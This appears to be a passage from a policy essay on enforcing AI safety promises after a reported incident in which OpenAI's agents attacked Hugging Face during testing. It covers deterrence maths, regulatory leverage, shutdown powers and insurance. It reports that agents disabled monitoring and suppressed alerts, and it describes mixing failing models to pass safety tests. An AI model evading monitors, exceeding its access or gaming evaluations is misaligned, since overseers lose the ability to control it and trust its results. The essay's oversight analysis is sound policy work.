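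An injunction could change OpenAI's conduct more directly if the court wrote it precisely. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would lead to years of argument over what counts as adequate, particularly given California's strict standard of proof for contempt. The court could instead require OpenAI to run specified monitors on every hacking evaluation, stop a test as soon as an agent reaches an outside network, and report the breach to the state within a fixed number of hours. It could then use the logs to check whether the company had met each requirement.

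A court order requiring OpenAI to use specific monitors would also have to require regular checks that the monitors still worked, preferably by someone outside OpenAI. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If agents could switch off the monitors the court named, a company could turn on every one of them and still have no working oversight.

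California also has a financial interest in the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says this funding helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state may therefore prefer a settlement that makes testing safer over one that seriously damages the company. A settlement could also come much sooner than a judgment, but it probably would not include a finding on whether OpenAI misled anyone.

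On 22 November, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer would have been due in mid-December at the earliest. A ruling on whether OpenAI's testing broke the law could take years.

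## Are penalties after the fact enough?

California's lawsuit may cost OpenAI money and change how it runs its tests, but any ruling will come long after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Penalties of this kind can keep developers to their promises only if authorities find out about breaches and can prove them. The penalty a company expects must also exceed its gain from the breach, and the company must respond to that expectation. If a breach still causes harm, the company must be able to repair the harm or pay for it.

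The premise that harm can be reversed matters more than the premise that violations will be reliably detected, because a larger penalty can in theory make up for weak detection but not for irreversible harm.

### How many breaches come to light

Nobody knows how many broken AI safety promises stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whose earlier work showed who exposes corporate fraud, later estimated how much goes undetected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies until the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors began checking those companies for fraud.

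The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before this scrutiny, so the scrutiny could not have deterred them. They also checked that Andersen's clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies between 1998 and 2000. If the two groups were equally honest, the extra frauds found among Andersen's clients show how many normally go undetected.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about a third of frauds come to light, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 percent. The true share may be lower, because even the intense scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's clients after the audit firm collapsed probably missed some frauds. In most of the cases, companies settled the allegations, so no court established that anyone had intended to deceive.

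The estimate may be too optimistic for AI safety promises, because outsiders see less evidence of a skipped test than of a fraud. But there are only a few frontier developers, and many people watch them. An authority could also improve detection without approving anything in advance, for example with random inspections like those that reduced injuries in California workplaces.

### What an outsider can prove

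It is easier to prove that a company skipped a promised test than to prove what its model can do. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that incentives cannot enforce some rules about models if the regulator sees only the models' outputs. In their setup, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and earns an amount that depends on its test results. The regulator wants compliant providers to expect a profit and all others to expect none.

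Suppose a model must score above 75 percent on each of two safety tests. Model A scores 100 on the first and 60 on the second, while model B scores 60 and 100, so both fail. A company that sends each question to one of them at random will score about 80 on both tests and pass.

Changing the rewards doesn't solve this. The mixture's expected reward is the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither can expect to recover the entry fee, the mixture can't either. But a single model that scored 80 on both tests would produce the same results as the mixture, so it couldn't recover the fee either. The regulator therefore has to tolerate the trick or drive out an honest company. Singh and colleagues prove that incentives can avoid this dilemma only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. Checklists with several separate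 requirements usually violate the first condition.

The proof assumes that the regulator can't look inside the company. An investigator with access to the company's servers would see two models, just as one with the testing team's files would see that a test was missing. So it is reasonable to assume that broken promises about specific actions can be discovered, provided that someone can get the records.

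### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker (1968) treated breaking a rule as a choice people make when it pays. On his account, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

> detection probability × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose the invented developer would gain $50 million by skipping its test and releasing its model early, and the detection probability is 0.3. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If N is the number of violations a court counts, the penalty deters the developer only if:

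> 0.3 × N × $1 million > $50 million, so N > 166.7

The court would have to count 167 violations and impose the maximum for each. If it counted each day the untested model stayed online as a separate violation, it would reach that number after about five and a half months. If it counted the release as one violation, the expected penalty would be $300,000.

A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the maximum for large companies under the EU's AI Act, rises with the company's turnover. With the same gain and detection probability, it deters a developer whose turnover exceeds about $5.6 billion.

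| Maximum fine | Amount | Expected cost at 0.3 | Exceeds the $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| $1 million each, 167 violations | $167 million | $50.1 million | Just |
| 3% of $2 billion turnover | $60 million | $18 million | No |
| 3% of $5.6 billion turnover | $168 million | $50.4 million | Just |
| 3% of $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $180 million | Yes |

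The percentage fine looks strong in the last row partly because the gain stays at $50 million. A larger company would probably gain more from an early release. At a detection probability of 0.3, the expected fine is 0.9 percent of annual turnover, or about three days' sales. A company of any size would profit from a breach that earned it more than that.

These figures also hold only if every detected breach leads to the maximum penalty. If the state won only 70 percent of the cases it detected, the chance of paying would fall to 0.21, and deterrence would take 239 violations under SB 53's cap. Disgorgement alone would not be enough either, because a developer with a 0.3 chance of losing its $50 million gain would expect to lose only $15 million of it.

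Becker's formula suggests raising the fine, because fines cost the state much less than inspections. At the extreme, the state would inspect very rarely and bankrupt anyone it found guilty, however little harm they had done. Governments seldom go that far. In this example, deterring a single violation would take a penalty of about $167 million, a third of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. New York recently lowered its penalties instead, cutting the maximums by 90 percent before its law took effect.

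A developer that breaks its promises may also lose customers, face an injunction or have to answer questions under oath. These consequences could easily be worse than SB 53's fines, but they too depend on someone finding the breach.

### Why companies comply when fines are low

American environmental enforcement has long been weaker than Becker's formula requires. *Regulatory Dealing* describes an apparent paradox in which the EPA rarely pursues the violators it observes, and those it does pursue can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies still comply much of the time. Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988 with a model in which a regulator sorts companies into two groups by past conduct, and inspects and fines one group more heavily.

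Suppose compliance costs a factory $100,000 a year. Inspectors visit factories on the ordinary list once every four years on average, and they move violators to a watch list without fining them. They visit factories on the watch list once every two years on average and fine violators $150,000. The expected fine for a violator on the watch list is $75,000 a year, so a manager who considered only the current year would never comply.

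But the inspectors also return a factory to the ordinary list when they find it complying. A factory that complies only while on the watch list spends an average of two years there, at a total cost of $200,000, followed by four years on the ordinary list at no cost. That averages about $33,000 a year, less than half the $75,000 it would pay by always violating. The factory therefore complies a third of the time, even though the expected fine in any year is no more than the cost of complying.

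The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two such groups. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than predicted, though a simple model of imperfect decision-making could explain the difference. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes another explanation, that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. Companies may also comply because their managers consider a rule legitimate or worry about their reputation.

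The fraud research is compatible with this pattern. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The rest do not, although they would probably get away with it about two times in three. But the researchers also estimate that 41 percent of companies misstate their accounts in an average year, even excluding clerical errors, so compliance depends greatly on the rule.

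American law puts some of the pressure Harrington described on AI developers. An FTC order works a little like the watch list, but a company can't shorten a 20-year order simply by behaving well, whereas a factory can get off the watch list by complying. New York's law triples the maximum penalty after a first violation. SB 53 has no such increase, and no routine inspections that could become more frequent after a violation.

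A developer may also respond to penalties in ways the regulator didn't intend. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) point out in *Certainty & Severity of Sanctions* that people can often stay out of a regulatory scheme altogether, and that when they can, raising the penalty and raising the chance of detection can have opposite effects. A large AI company can't avoid SB 53 so easily, but it can publish a thinner framework. Some companies may hardly respond to penalties at all. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition for market share and overconfident founders distort decisions in the frontier AI industry. A founder who is sure that a model is safe may see little reason to delay its release for a test.

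### Shavell's four factors

The remaining premise, that companies can repair or pay for the harm they cause, is the hardest to defend for the most severe AI risks. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability, which makes people pay after they cause harm, with safety regulation, which constrains their conduct beforehand. He identified four factors that should determine which to use. A penalty for breaking a safety commitment falls between the two, because the state can impose it before any harm occurs, but only after a breach.

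If companies understand a risk better than officials do, it can make sense to let companies choose their own precautions and hold them responsible for the results. Frontier AI fits this description, since most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). But developers' knowledge is also limited. For example, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

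When other companies build products on a model, knowledge about it is also split between them and the developer. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that developers know a model's weaknesses but may not know how customers will use it, and that customers may not know those weaknesses. They argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks, both because of this split and because AI agents can act in ways nobody foresaw. Their study mainly concerns businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, so their argument applies less strongly to a developer's promise about tests it runs itself.

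A company can't lose more than it owns, so penalties may not be enough to deter it from risking greater harm. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. Raising the fine would not help, because the company could not pay it.

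Those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit because their victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it. Someone injured by a biological weapon might never find out whether the attacker had used an AI model, let alone which one. This possibility favours checks before release. An incident report can identify the developer, but only if the developer has recognised its own part in the incident.

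Liability costs less to administer than prior regulation because it uses courts and investigators only when something goes wrong, whereas prior regulation involves everyone it covers. Checking every driver before every journey would be impractical, but there are few enough frontier developers to make the cost of checking them manageable. California has kept the number of companies with the heavier duties small. Amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Experts' time may be harder to find than money, and waiting for experts could delay useful models.

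In his companion model, Shavell found that using both approaches is generally better than using either alone. He also concluded that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. For frontier AI, this suggests relying on penalties for breaches such as a late report, and adding an earlier check where one decision could cause enormous harm. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case, because a court can't recall the copies.

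### The case for waiting

Prior approval would require an agency to decide in advance what counts as safe, and a test that worked for this year's AI models might fail for next year's. If the agency wrote the test into a regulation, developers might have to keep running it after it had proved useless. A court judging a breach afterwards can consider what went wrong and what the developer knew at the time.

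Approval agencies also make mistakes. American regulators certified both Volkswagen's diesels and the Boeing 737 MAX, and both manufacturers later admitted misleading a regulator. An AI developer could also mislead a licensing office and might then cite the licence in its defence, so someone still has to investigate after approval. An agency may also delay a useful product too long, because the public can see the harm from a wrongly approved product but rarely notices the benefits lost during a delay.

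California faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required risk assessments, safeguards and third-party auditing before developers released their models, and banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the later compromise.

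Waiting makes most sense if small failures come before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but limited, and within about two months Newsom asked for recommendations that included some of what he had vetoed. If the first serious failure had been a biological attack, the state would have learned the same lesson only after much greater harm. People who disagree about penalties therefore disagree partly about how much warning the public will get.

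### California's recommendations of November 2026

California responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November 2026, the day the state sued OpenAI. The report proposes that the state set baseline safety, security and transparency standards for major developers, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed outside organisations would turn those standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that testing would continue throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

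Under this system, the hypothetical developer could no longer decide alone which biological weapons test to run and whether its model had passed. It is less clear whether a model that failed could still be sold. The legislature would have to decide that, and barring the sale would turn compulsory testing into a system of prior approval.

The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign the work to auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, instead of letting developers hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The state could revoke the licences of auditors who lost their independence or lacked the necessary skills.

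Several other proposals would improve enforcement after the fact. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development.

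The most drastic proposal would let officials order a developer to shut down a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order.

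This power could have helped in July if officials had known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. But OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, so a faster legal power would have achieved nothing without faster detection. Developers would also have to show that they could switch off their own models, which would at least reveal a faulty shutdown mechanism before an emergency.

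None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Members could introduce bills from 7 December, and CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. Under California's new audit laws, auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law do not have to register until January 2029, according to Mondaq. Under one of these laws, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for AI harms, which may persuade companies to seek audits voluntarily but could also reward superficial ones.

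A review before release may have little force if the reviewers can't block the release. In May 2026, Hatheway described a federal proposal under which intelligence and cybersecurity officials would review new models without necessarily being able to block them. She argued that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Such a review might still help later enforcement, because a company that released a model after an official warning could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

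### Contracts that let an outsider stop work

Without waiting for legislation, a developer could sign a contract that lets an outsider stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as the second of three steps. In the first, the developer would publish who can stop its work, who answers for each important decision, and how long it takes to build its systems and how long to check them. In the third, a law would make the arrangement last. The paper recommends that developers take only the first step now, because one company can do it alone without slowing down.

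Suppose the invented developer signed a contract with a testing organisation that barred any release until the organisation had approved the biological weapons test. If the developer prepared to release the model anyway, the testers could ask a judge for an injunction before anyone outside the company had used it. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see the same problem, but they could only report it.

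The developer would still have to agree to the contract, and it might refuse to renew one that had prevented an important release. A tester who wanted more work might also hesitate to say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, because a stop that nobody has tried is "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee partly meets this standard. Its chair testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

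Developers could also decide in advance which conditions trigger a stop. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices move by a set amount, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The threshold in the invented commitment could work the same way if the contract named the score and the person who measures it.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could address the problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. If the law required developers to insure against catastrophic harm, victims would have another source of compensation, and insurers would have a reason to check a developer's precautions before covering it. An insurer could inspect the company, charge more for careless testing, or refuse cover until the company fixed a problem.

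Insurance can also make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers in other industries have sometimes failed to do this because they charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

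To avoid these failures, Trout proposes a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, this would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and so have a reason to want the other developers supervised. The mandate would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer using one would largely be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, although he says it did not fund the research.

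Insurers would find it difficult to price the cover because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. A cap on payouts would also weaken the insurer's incentive to improve safety. If the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to pay for precautions that only reduced the damage from $100 billion to $1 billion.
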